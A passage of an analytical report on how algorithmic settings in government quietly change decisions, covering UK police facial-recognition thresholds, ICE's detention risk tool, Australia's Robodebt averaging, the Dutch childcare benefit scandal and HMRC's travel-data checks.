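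If instead the old threshold never returned a wrong face, all 56 points would be correct matches, and the higher threshold would have lost three-quarters of the suspects the police used to find. That could happen if CCTV stills are so poor that even the right face gets a low score. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the police would have to follow up a sample of the lost matches to find out where.

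Some evidence from Scotland supports the first reading. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 produced no match or intelligence lead. The review may have counted as matches only those an operator confirmed, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 56%, but it suggests that a returned candidate is often no use.

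It isn't surprising that the forces pushed for the old threshold, since they could see within weeks that their lists were shorter. Wrong matches are much harder to count, and Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. In Akhtyamov's simulated credit screening, staff mostly saw the false alarms, so the pressure was to flag fewer cases.

### An undisclosed setting

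The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office disclosed in its summary that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, a threshold of 0.85 gives only 97.4%, which suggests that the police use about 0.80 or lower. If this inference is right, their setting is in the range where the laboratory found large differences between groups.

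The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had found out only the week before and called this disappointing. In its summary, the Home Office listed new training reminders, updated equality assessments and a replacement algorithm as responses to the test results, but did not mention that police had raised the threshold and lowered it again.

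### The case for the lower threshold

The Home Office says in its defence that the algorithm makes no decisions. A trained user and an investigating officer must both examine every possible match and find other evidence before acting. If those checks work, a wrong candidate wastes a little of an operator's time, whereas a missing one could leave a violent crime unsolved. The chiefs' council also recorded that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. A search tool whose results people check carefully can reasonably run at a looser setting than one that triggers arrests directly.

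Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, were less reassured. APCC (2025), a statement from their national association, described "a concerning in-built bias". The commissioners said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

In January 2026, police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after a search of the database pointed to him. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that Thames Valley Police said the decision to arrest also followed a human visual assessment. That safeguard didn't prevent the mistake. The force later wrote that bias in the technology may have caused the arrest, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. One arrest can't show how often this happens, or whether a higher threshold would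 have prevented it.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the checks more widely at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

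The inspectors also found officers uploading blurred probe images and pictures with several faces, which are very different from the laboratory's conditions. Forces had also kept custody photos they should have deleted, which put some people at a risk of false matches that they would not otherwise have faced. The chiefs' council replied that it remained committed to ethical and proportionate use, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's possibilities.

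These findings weaken the defence but don't refute it, because the inspectors described only some investigators and a small number of cases. But the defence depends on the quality of human review, and a lower threshold gives reviewers more wrong faces to reject, all of which the software rated as similar.

The number of possible matches may have grown since 2024. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-matching software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. This may not be the same measure as the 56% in the chiefs' documents, so it doesn't establish that the threshold has moved again. Outsiders can't check because the setting is secret.

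### Live cameras and published thresholds

Police are more open about thresholds in live facial recognition, where cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* lists settings from forces' documents. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, with 0.6 as its minimum. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its policy allows a lower setting only "with a full rationale" in an application. Essex Police has used 55 since August 2024 and published several paragraphs explaining why.

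Each algorithm has its own scale, so none of these numbers is meaningfully stricter or looser than 0.80 on the national database. But anyone can compare a force's published threshold with the one it used the year before.

The Metropolitan Police also publishes results, so the public can count the errors. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and led to 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten is too few to estimate error rates by group, particularly without knowing who walked past the cameras.

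Published numbers can be misleading too. POST gives the threshold behind those results as 0.6, but the force's own report says it was 0.64 throughout what seems to be the same period. Publishing a threshold also didn't guarantee that Essex had chosen a good one. Two studies that the force commissioned disagreed about bias. The ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused its cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

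Legal pressure probably explains part of the difference in openness. Since a Court of Appeal ruling in 2020, forces have had to tell the public when they use live cameras. *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion before the London Assembly in July, noted that the High Court had recently found the Metropolitan Police's live policy compatible with human rights law. Live use is also visible to campaigners, who can see the vans, and to people stopped in the street, while a search of old custody photos happens out of sight. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the ICO's audit of forces' data protection found better compliance for live cameras than for retrospective searches.

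### A new algorithm and a planned law

In December 2025, the Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm and would test it in operation early in 2026. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In its summary, the Home Office says only that police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". Whether they use it that way will depend on the threshold they choose, and the old threshold won't apply to the new software.

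It is unclear whether the replacement is in use. The Home Office expected it to become operational in 2026, but the inspectors reported in November that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That suggests police were using the old software for at least part of the inspection.

No Act of Parliament yet deals specifically with facial recognition, so police rely on common law, general legislation, codes of practice and their own policies. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promised a statute that would set out specific powers and duties and create an independent oversight body able to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

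William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, supports the plan but finds it short on detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how national technical standards will emerge, and what will go into the Act and what into a code of practice. Those choices will affect whether police chiefs can still change a threshold on their own. He expects the details in a forthcoming Police Reform Bill.

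### Who changed what, who could see it, and which procedure they skipped

The chiefs' council changed the threshold both times, the second time after pressure from police forces. Both changes were hidden decisions rather than drift, because senior officers knew about the bias and weighed it against the loss of leads. The first change protected people from false matches, but the chiefs could withdraw that protection within a month because they had introduced it as a setting.

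Chiefs and the forces that complained could see the change as it happened, but the ICO and the people in the 19 million photos could not. Those people have no way of knowing that they have appeared on a candidate list. A later investigation may also find little, because police failed to log some of their searches, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection.

As far as the public record shows, there was no set procedure for changing this threshold, so the chiefs didn't skip one. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality, and the Home Office says the chiefs' council updated its assessments in response to the laboratory's report. But that duty doesn't determine what the threshold should be or who may change it.

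## Do the officials who approve each case stop the rule from moving?

The Home Office defended its face-matching software on the grounds that a person checks every match. Many agencies make this argument, which implies that changing a setting changes only the advice officials receive. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) unintentionally tested this on 5 June 2017, when it reprogrammed the software that advises officers on whom to detain so that it could no longer recommend release. Officers and their supervisors could still release people, but they did so about half as often as before.

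### How the risk tool works

When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it must decide whether to hold that person while the case proceeds. Detention is mandatory for some groups, such as people with certain criminal convictions. For everyone else, the statute lets ICE detain them, set a bond of at least $1,500 or release them without bond. Regulations require ICE to judge each person's danger to the public and risk of flight. None of the software changes described below altered the text of these rules.

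Since January 2013, officers across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs it from more than 1,700 pages of ICE documents, which took years of requests and a lawsuit to obtain. The program combines criminal and immigration records with answers from an interview. It adds points for danger, mainly for past offences, and scores flight risk separately. The flight risk score rises if someone has broken the terms of a bond and falls if they have family nearby. Two thresholds on each scale divide people into low, medium and high risk, and a grid gives a recommendation for each of the nine combinations.

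At first the program had four possible outputs: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which leaves the case open. An officer records whether they agree with the output, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Supervisors must write an explanation when they override a recommendation, but not when the program leaves the case open, because there is no recommendation to override.

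### Before and after 5 June 2017

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before a software update with decisions made just after it, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The mix of people arrested, the mood among officers and the political pressure on them usually change over weeks or months, so a sudden jump on the day of the update is probably due to the update. The method would mislead if ICE had done something else that day, such as sending officers a new instruction.

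Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The program now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers departed from those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors reinforced the new setting, because they became more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the program's advice.

Releases fell by half after ICE removed the release recommendations, even though officers had already been overriding well over half of them. Hausman notes that ICE made another change at the same time, after which the program left two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. The invented figures below, given per 1,000 people, are consistent with the reported results and show how that change could help explain the drop.

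| Program's output | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 240 | 72 | 80 | 24 |
| Detain | 710 | 7 | 920 | 23 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 47 |

In this example, supervisors release 30% of the people whose cases the program leaves open, both before and after the change. They override 1% of detention recommendations before it and 2.5% after, so they have become a little more independent. Releases still fall by half, because the program now recommends detention for many more people.

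Most of the fall in the example comes from the open cases, and the same may be true of the real fall. In ICE's national figures for early 2013, which Evans and Koulish obtained, the program recommended release for 0.8% of people, while supervisors released 10%. Nearly all of those released had no recommendation for release, most likely because the program had left their cases open. If so, removing the "release" recommendation may have mattered less than the less noticed change in the open cases. ICE also altered the flight-risk scores, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

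ICE described the change as modest. "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers," a spokesperson said in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. The statement was accurate, but releases had still halved. The spokesperson also said the program could still make recommendations on bond. That account of ICE's own settings seems to have been out of date, because according to Evans and Koulish, ICE had removed the program's ability to recommend bond in February 2015.

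### Officers in New York moved first

Hausman's result shows that the software changed decisions, but not that it started the trend. In January 2017, President Trump issued an executive order on immigration enforcement, and the homeland security secretary followed it with instructions to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that overrides at ICE's New York office then rose from about 15% of recommendations in February to almost 40% in May among people the software rated a low danger to the public. Overrides dropped quickly in June, once the software had stopped recommending release.

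The override rate fell in June because the program now recommended what officers were already doing, not because they had gone back to releasing people. A manager watching only that rate would have seen a problem in May and a recovery in June.

In *Declaration of David Hausman*, a court filing on the same office, Hausman (2020) counted decisions for people the program rated low on both danger and flight risk, by year and before and after 5 June 2017. Subtracting one set of totals from the other separates the 2017 decisions made before that date from those made after it, which can be used to estimate how much of the change came before the software update.

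| Period | People rated low on both | Released without bond | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 179 | 54% |
| 2015 | 124 | 29 | 23% |
| 2016 | 113 | 47 | 42% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 31 | 20% |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 2 | 2% |
| 2018 | 163 | 5 | 3% |

In the first five months of 2017, the program recommended release for 148 of these people, but officials detained at least 116 of them without bond. Officials' manual decisions had already halved the release rate before the software change, after which it fell to almost zero and stayed there.

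Officers first began to apply a stricter standard under political direction, and the tool's new setting then extended it to most of the people they had still been releasing. The New York office might have reached 2% without the update, but a gradual hardening of attitudes would not explain the abrupt national fall in June. The numbers in New York are small, and the mix of people arrested was also changing. Hausman, a former civil liberties lawyer, wrote the declaration for people suing ICE, and its claim that the tool's recommendations "precipitated" the change in final decisions is stronger than its tables support.

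Koulish and Evans argue that officers' overrides "trained" the program to stop recommending release. For 2017, the evidence is mostly timing. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) reports a statement from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, that linked the removal of the release recommendation to Trump's order. The order could have caused both the overrides and the new setting, without the overrides causing the new setting.

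In any case, the June change was a hidden decision and not drift, because ICE's managers chose it. A federal judge who in 2020 told the New York office to drop any stricter evaluation adopted that month thought its exact origin unimportant. Whether the tool, the arresting officers or their supervisors were responsible "really does not make a difference", the judge said, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*

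### A tool rewritten to agree with its reviewers

The evidence that overrides reshaped the software is much stronger for the earlier years. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the program between 2012 and 2016. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of its recommendations, and ICE treated this largely as a fault in the program. In January 2014, headquarters changed the scoring and told field offices that the new version would better match "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated". It therefore expected fewer overrides.

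One of the changes lowered the maximum danger score for low risk from 4 to 3. Two recent traffic offences were worth 4 points, so a person with that record went from low to medium risk. If that person also had a low flight risk, the program no longer recommended release and instead left the decision to the supervisor. The supervisor could then detain the person without having to override the program or explain why. In February 2015 ICE cut the score for most traffic offences to zero, and the same record became low risk again.

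The 2014 version was more lenient in some ways, treating petty theft less severely and giving more credit for family ties. It can also be right to revise a tool because experienced staff keep rejecting its advice. In early 2013, supervisors most often overrode the program because it recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation process in which detention is mandatory. They were right to reject those recommendations, and ICE was right to change the program.

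The second most common reason was that some field offices refused bond to anyone with a drunk-driving arrest or conviction, whatever the program advised. ICE responded by checking whether it should change the scoring. To find out whether the officers' decisions or the program's recommendations were better for these people, ICE would have needed to know how many of those released went on to commit crimes or disappear. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and the later changes, and received none. They conclude that detention habits were determining the risk scores that were supposed to guide detention.

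Officers depart from the tool's recommendation, the agency adjusts the scores to match, and the next officer sees the old departure as a risk rating. This is a human version of the feedback loop in which a model learns from its own past decisions. The override rate falls, which looks like evidence that the tool has improved.

By February 2015 the flight-risk scores had little to do with how likely someone was to abscond. President Obama had announced that enforcement would concentrate on recent arrivals, among others, and ICE gave 14 points for flight risk to anyone who had entered without authorization after 1 January 2014. Nine points were enough for a high rating, and ties to the community could subtract six at most, so these people's ratings depended mainly on when they had entered.

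Supervisors reviewing a case could look at the individual factors behind a rating, but the program did not require them to. Immigration judges who heard challenges to detention did not see the program's results, and neither did the detainees or their lawyers.

### When reviewers do override

ICE officers often rejected the program's advice, almost always in favour of detention. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers disagreed more with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones. The Obama administration had introduced the tool partly to nudge officers toward less detention. Human review did stop the rule from moving that way, since officers who favoured detention kept overriding the recommendations meant to reduce it. When the program's settings later moved toward detention, human review did almost nothing to stop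 the change.

One plausible reason is that officers are more likely to be blamed for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble and turned up in court, because only the first mistake becomes visible. British police forces faced a similar imbalance when they pushed for the looser face-matching threshold.

Reviewers' standards also changed. Koulish and Calvo report that officers' rate of disagreement with the software roughly tripled, from about 4% to almost 14%, as the 2016 election approached, although ICE kept using the same version. Disagreement was also higher on Thursdays than on Fridays. They attribute the rise before the election to officers' political preferences, and note that the officers' union had endorsed Trump. Some of the rise could reflect changes in caseload, which also affected disagreement in their data. Either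 way, a person who reviews every case does not provide a fixed standard for noticing that the software has changed.

Judges override risk tools much more often than ICE officers do, and sometimes toward leniency. In criminal bail figures that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that advises on which offenders to divert from prison. According to Hausman's summary, judges rejected 57% of its recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it. Hausman knows of no setting besides ICE in which officials almost never overrode advice to detain, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. A judge doesn't need a superior's approval, but an ICE officer's recommendation to release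 goes to a supervisor, who may refuse it.

A changed setting can still influence officials who exercise independent judgment. Hausman also cites Albright's research on criminal bail, which found that decisions responded strongly when the algorithm's recommendations changed. Judges can reject a large share of recommendations and still be influenced by the rest, so a high override rate doesn't prove that a new threshold will have little effect.

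The effort involved probably matters too. An ICE supervisor has to write a justification to override the program but not to agree with it. Hausman cites work by Mummolo on New York City, where requiring officers to write more about each street stop reduced the number of stops and raised the share of searches that found contraband. Having to explain an override may similarly discourage supervisors from departing from the program's recommendation. ICE could also have used paperwork to encourage restraint, by requiring a written reason for every detention of a low-risk person, whatever the program recommended.

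Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies give false reassurance about faulty tools. The ICE record supports the second point better than the first. ICE officers could and did overrule the software, but nobody had asked them to defend the previous standard. They were supposed to decide one case at a time, and they could not see a change in the overall release rate from any single case.

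### Human review as grounds for an exemption

Agencies now use the presence of a human reviewer to decide which safeguards an AI system needs. An April 2025 policy from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, monitor them for harm and give affected people a way to appeal, among other safeguards. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The policy presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular system is not.

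DHS has used that option often. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active systems that DHS classed as high-impact in January and another 46 that it presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the technology only supports decisions. DHS reasoned similarly under the previous administration's policy. Just Security describes ICE tools for translating and extracting information from phones and email that DHS classed as not affecting rights because a person reviews the output.

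In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this reasoning a fallacy. Her example is a network of surveillance towers whose software alerts border agents when it detects a likely person. DHS considers the towers low-impact because they only give alerts. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

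Hausman's findings strengthen her case. The ICE tool only gave advice, and two officials reviewed each recommendation, yet a new version halved releases. Knowing that a person makes the final decision therefore gives us little evidence about whether the software's output is a principal basis for it. Some supporting tools presumably do have little influence, so some of the 46 classifications may be right. To find out which, an agency would have to compare decisions with and without the tool, or before and after a change to it. The exemption removes the requirement for such testing, so the department can rely on human review without checking whether it works.

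The classifications can change with little explanation. When DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, it downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers from high-impact to "determined not". According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department gave no reason and erased the risk-management information it had published earlier. It did explain its downgrade of a visa database, and it moved one airport-security tool up to high-impact. The update also shows that ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had classed as high-impact. ICE had used the score since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while living in the community.

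Human review also costs money. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

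Rojas was talking about IT and network security, where an agency can often limit the damage by restricting what the software has access to. It is harder to see what would replace a reviewer in detention or benefits decisions. An agency short of staff would also probably keep the review step, but it could give each reviewer more cases. A person would still formally approve every case, but with less time to check the basis for a recommendation or write the explanation an override requires.

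## How did welfare agencies and health insurers come to apply standards nobody had enacted?

ICE's officers could reject the software's recommendation before the agency detained anyone. But welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain acted on a computer match or a missing receipt and left claimants to prove them wrong afterwards. In the United States, a health insurer's subsidiary reportedly used a forecast of how long patients would stay in a nursing home as a limit on their stay.

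### Averaging before and after Robodebt

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, each fortnightly income support payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight, so someone who runs out of work gets help straight away, even if they earned well earlier in the year. Recipients report their own earnings. The tax office has a separate record, supplied by employers, but it may show only a total for the year.

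The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had compared the two records for years and treated a discrepancy as a reason to look at someone's file. In 2015 it began piloting a scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, that treated the discrepancy as a debt unless the person could explain it. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Tasmanian Times' reprint of the Commission's overview, describes both procedures.

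| | Old procedure | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 files a year, those with the strongest signs of overpayment | 20,000 notices a week after the full launch in September 2016 |
| First step | An officer reads the file and contacts the person | Software sends the person online to explain the discrepancy |
| Who finds the missing details | The officer, who can require them from the employer | The recipient |
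| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic, unless the department accepts other evidence |
| Period | One year at a time | Several years at once, going back about five |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year, compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight, and invited them to explain any excess. It did this without making predictions or learning from data. If the person did not explain the excess, the department demanded money back. An officer might once have used an average after asking questions, but the system now used one whenever the person did not answer.

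The department had good reason to expect that many people would not respond. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. The department sent letters to the addresses on file, which could be years out of date, and staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The department's website told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Even people who logged in could end up with an averaged debt, because the system prompted them to confirm their annual total without a warning about how it would use the figure. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

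### A year of income, averaged

Suppose a student works full time for half the year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then studies for the other 13, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. The real rates are more complicated, but suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The student correctly reports zero earnings, receives 13 payments of A$500 and owes nothing.

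The employer tells the tax office that it paid the student A$26,000 that year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. Someone earning A$1,000 would get a benefit of only $500 - 0.5 \times 900 = 50$ dollars. The software therefore finds an overpayment of

$$13 \times (500 - 50) = 5{,}850 \text{ dollars}.$$

The scheme's 10% penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, nearly all of the A$6,500 the student received.

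If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each of the 13 working fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to specify a period shorter than the financial year. Two students with identical earnings could get different results because only one's employer gave exact dates. Averaging works well for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people who need income support for part of a year have uneven earnings.

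### What officials knew

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, took legal advice when it first heard of the idea. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates the advice to November 2014. The lawyers were concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act, and a policy adviser warned that debts calculated this way could be wrong. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

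Less than two weeks after he signed, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging was no longer part of the plan, since the proposal still included about the same number of reviews and nearly the same savings.

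The Royal Commission referred six people for further investigation. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on them and reached narrower conclusions than the Royal Commission had. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It judged that there was too little admissible evidence to refer either of them for prosecution. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services.

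The department kept receiving warnings after the launch. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts because an average cannot show what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department looked for other evidence in those cases but kept averaging in the rest, which it could do more easily because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had requested the advice never had it finalized. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised against the method. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts.

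Officials at Human Services changed what counted as proof of a debt without seeking an Act of Parliament. The Royal Commission observed that such an Act would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had already received their money, and would certainly have met opposition. Lawyers and policy staff at the sister department could see the problem with the change from 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left it out, and the debt notices sent to recipients did not explain the calculation. The evidence points to a hidden decision on the central rule by people who knew at least that its legality was in doubt. Some other errors were unintended. The department launched the system in haste, and when the system failed to match an employer's name, it sometimes counted the same earnings twice.

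### A discretion the software left out

The same agency, by then renamed Services Australia, later had the reverse problem, when a written rule changed but the software did not. Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who persistently failed, without a reasonable excuse, to complete required tasks such as attending appointments. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

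The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had altered the computer system. As soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment, so the official never considered the new question. By July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully.

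The department's explanation describes a rule that nobody chose. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Both agencies thought the amendment merely described what they already did. Job seekers could see that their payments had stopped, but not that the law now allowed another outcome. Parliament had followed the procedure for changing the rule, but the agencies had no reliable process for updating the software to match.

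That account explains how the error began better than how it ended. The Ombudsman also found that the department delayed significantly in pausing cancellations after it identified the problem, and the old rule continued in the meantime with officials' knowledge. The employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations that a second report directed at it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). It has since set aside money for compensation and promised to remove automated decisions where the law requires a person to decide, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

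### Missing receipts in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefit faced several strict rules, each making the next harsher. The tax office, which paid the benefit, used a risk model to choose which claims to check. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy based on this model that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. The office also admitted putting 11,000 people through stricter checks because they had dual nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

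A high risk score only started a check, but the rule for recovering money made that check dangerous. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), an account of a parliamentary inquiry, parents had to repay all the benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes. Dienst Toeslagen's official compensation page, *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, gives the example of a parent who had to return a whole year's benefit because one month's receipt was missing.

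The third rule concerned blame. Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office, explains that officials labeled people with a term meaning "intent or gross negligence" if they suspected deliberate false statements or if information was missing. The second ground covers anyone who has lost a document. According to Dienst Toeslagen's *O/GS compensation*, people with the label could not get a payment plan suited to their income. Under the standard plan, they had to repay the whole debt within 24 months, whatever they could afford.

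Suppose a parent received €900 a month and lost one receipt. The parent would repay €900 under a proportionate rule, but owes the full year's €10,800 under the all-or-nothing rule. With the label, the parent has to repay that at €450 a month for two years.

Officials reportedly also inferred intent or gross negligence from the size of the debt alone. Accounts of the scandal often put the cut-off at €3,000, but that figure is hard to confirm, and the benefits office describes the label in terms of suspicion and missing information. If there was such a cut-off, the recovery rule could push parents over it. For the same lost receipt, the parent in the example would owe €900 under proportionate recovery, but more than three times the cut-off under all-or-nothing recovery. The agency would then be treating a debt inflated by its own method of calculation as evidence of the parent's bad intent.

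It is harder to say who changed the rule in the Dutch case than in Australia, because several institutions supplied parts of it. The tax office chose whom to check and how to apply the label. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had for years accepted the all-or-nothing approach as a reading of the law. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* covers both the decision to switch to proportionate amounts and the court's October 2019 rulings on the old approach. Parents could see the demands for money but not the risk score, and they often could not tell what they had done wrong.

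The extra screening of dual nationals is the clearest case of officials choosing knowingly, since the tax office has admitted it. The label relied on a rule that missing paperwork or a large debt proves bad intent, which is a presumption of guilt. One would expect a legislature to debate such a rule before anyone applied it, but officials introduced it as a working practice.

After the scandal, the government may have applied its compensation rule more loosely than it was written. The Dienst Toeslagen page says that parents who rightly had to repay, for instance because their income had changed, do not qualify for the €30,000. But the finance ministry paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 people who were not victims, a total of at least €600 million, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC summarized in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits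 scandal, sources say* (2026). Officials had warned against the payments, so if NRC's sources are right, people inside again knew that practice differed from the written rule.

### Travel records and British child benefit

A British case from 2025 involved both a hidden decision and an unplanned change. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but some don't report the move, so HMRC arranged for the Home Office to check claimants against airline passenger data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

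In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office gave HMRC the names of Child Benefit claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The data came from what passengers told airlines before travelling, so someone who cancelled a trip can appear to have left. Experienced HMRC staff therefore first checked payroll tax records for signs of a job in the UK, and removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit checks.

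The experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025, and the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. At a workshop in May, HMRC's operational and policy staff therefore moved the check to the end of the enquiry. HMRC would now stop a parent's payments before considering the evidence that had previously kept them going.

The other change was accidental. The Home Office data for the rollout covered absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, so a long trip several years earlier could now put a parent on the list. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot. The invented benefits agency had a similar problem when fraud became rarer.

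By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border looked as if they had never returned. Many parents who had travelled to Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning.

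The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of matches in the rollout were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The pilot figure is lower than 61% because it includes the matches that the payroll check removed. The two changes probably contributed to the fall, but HMRC attributes the fall to a later concession that let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The auditors warn that the process changed too much for a clean comparison.

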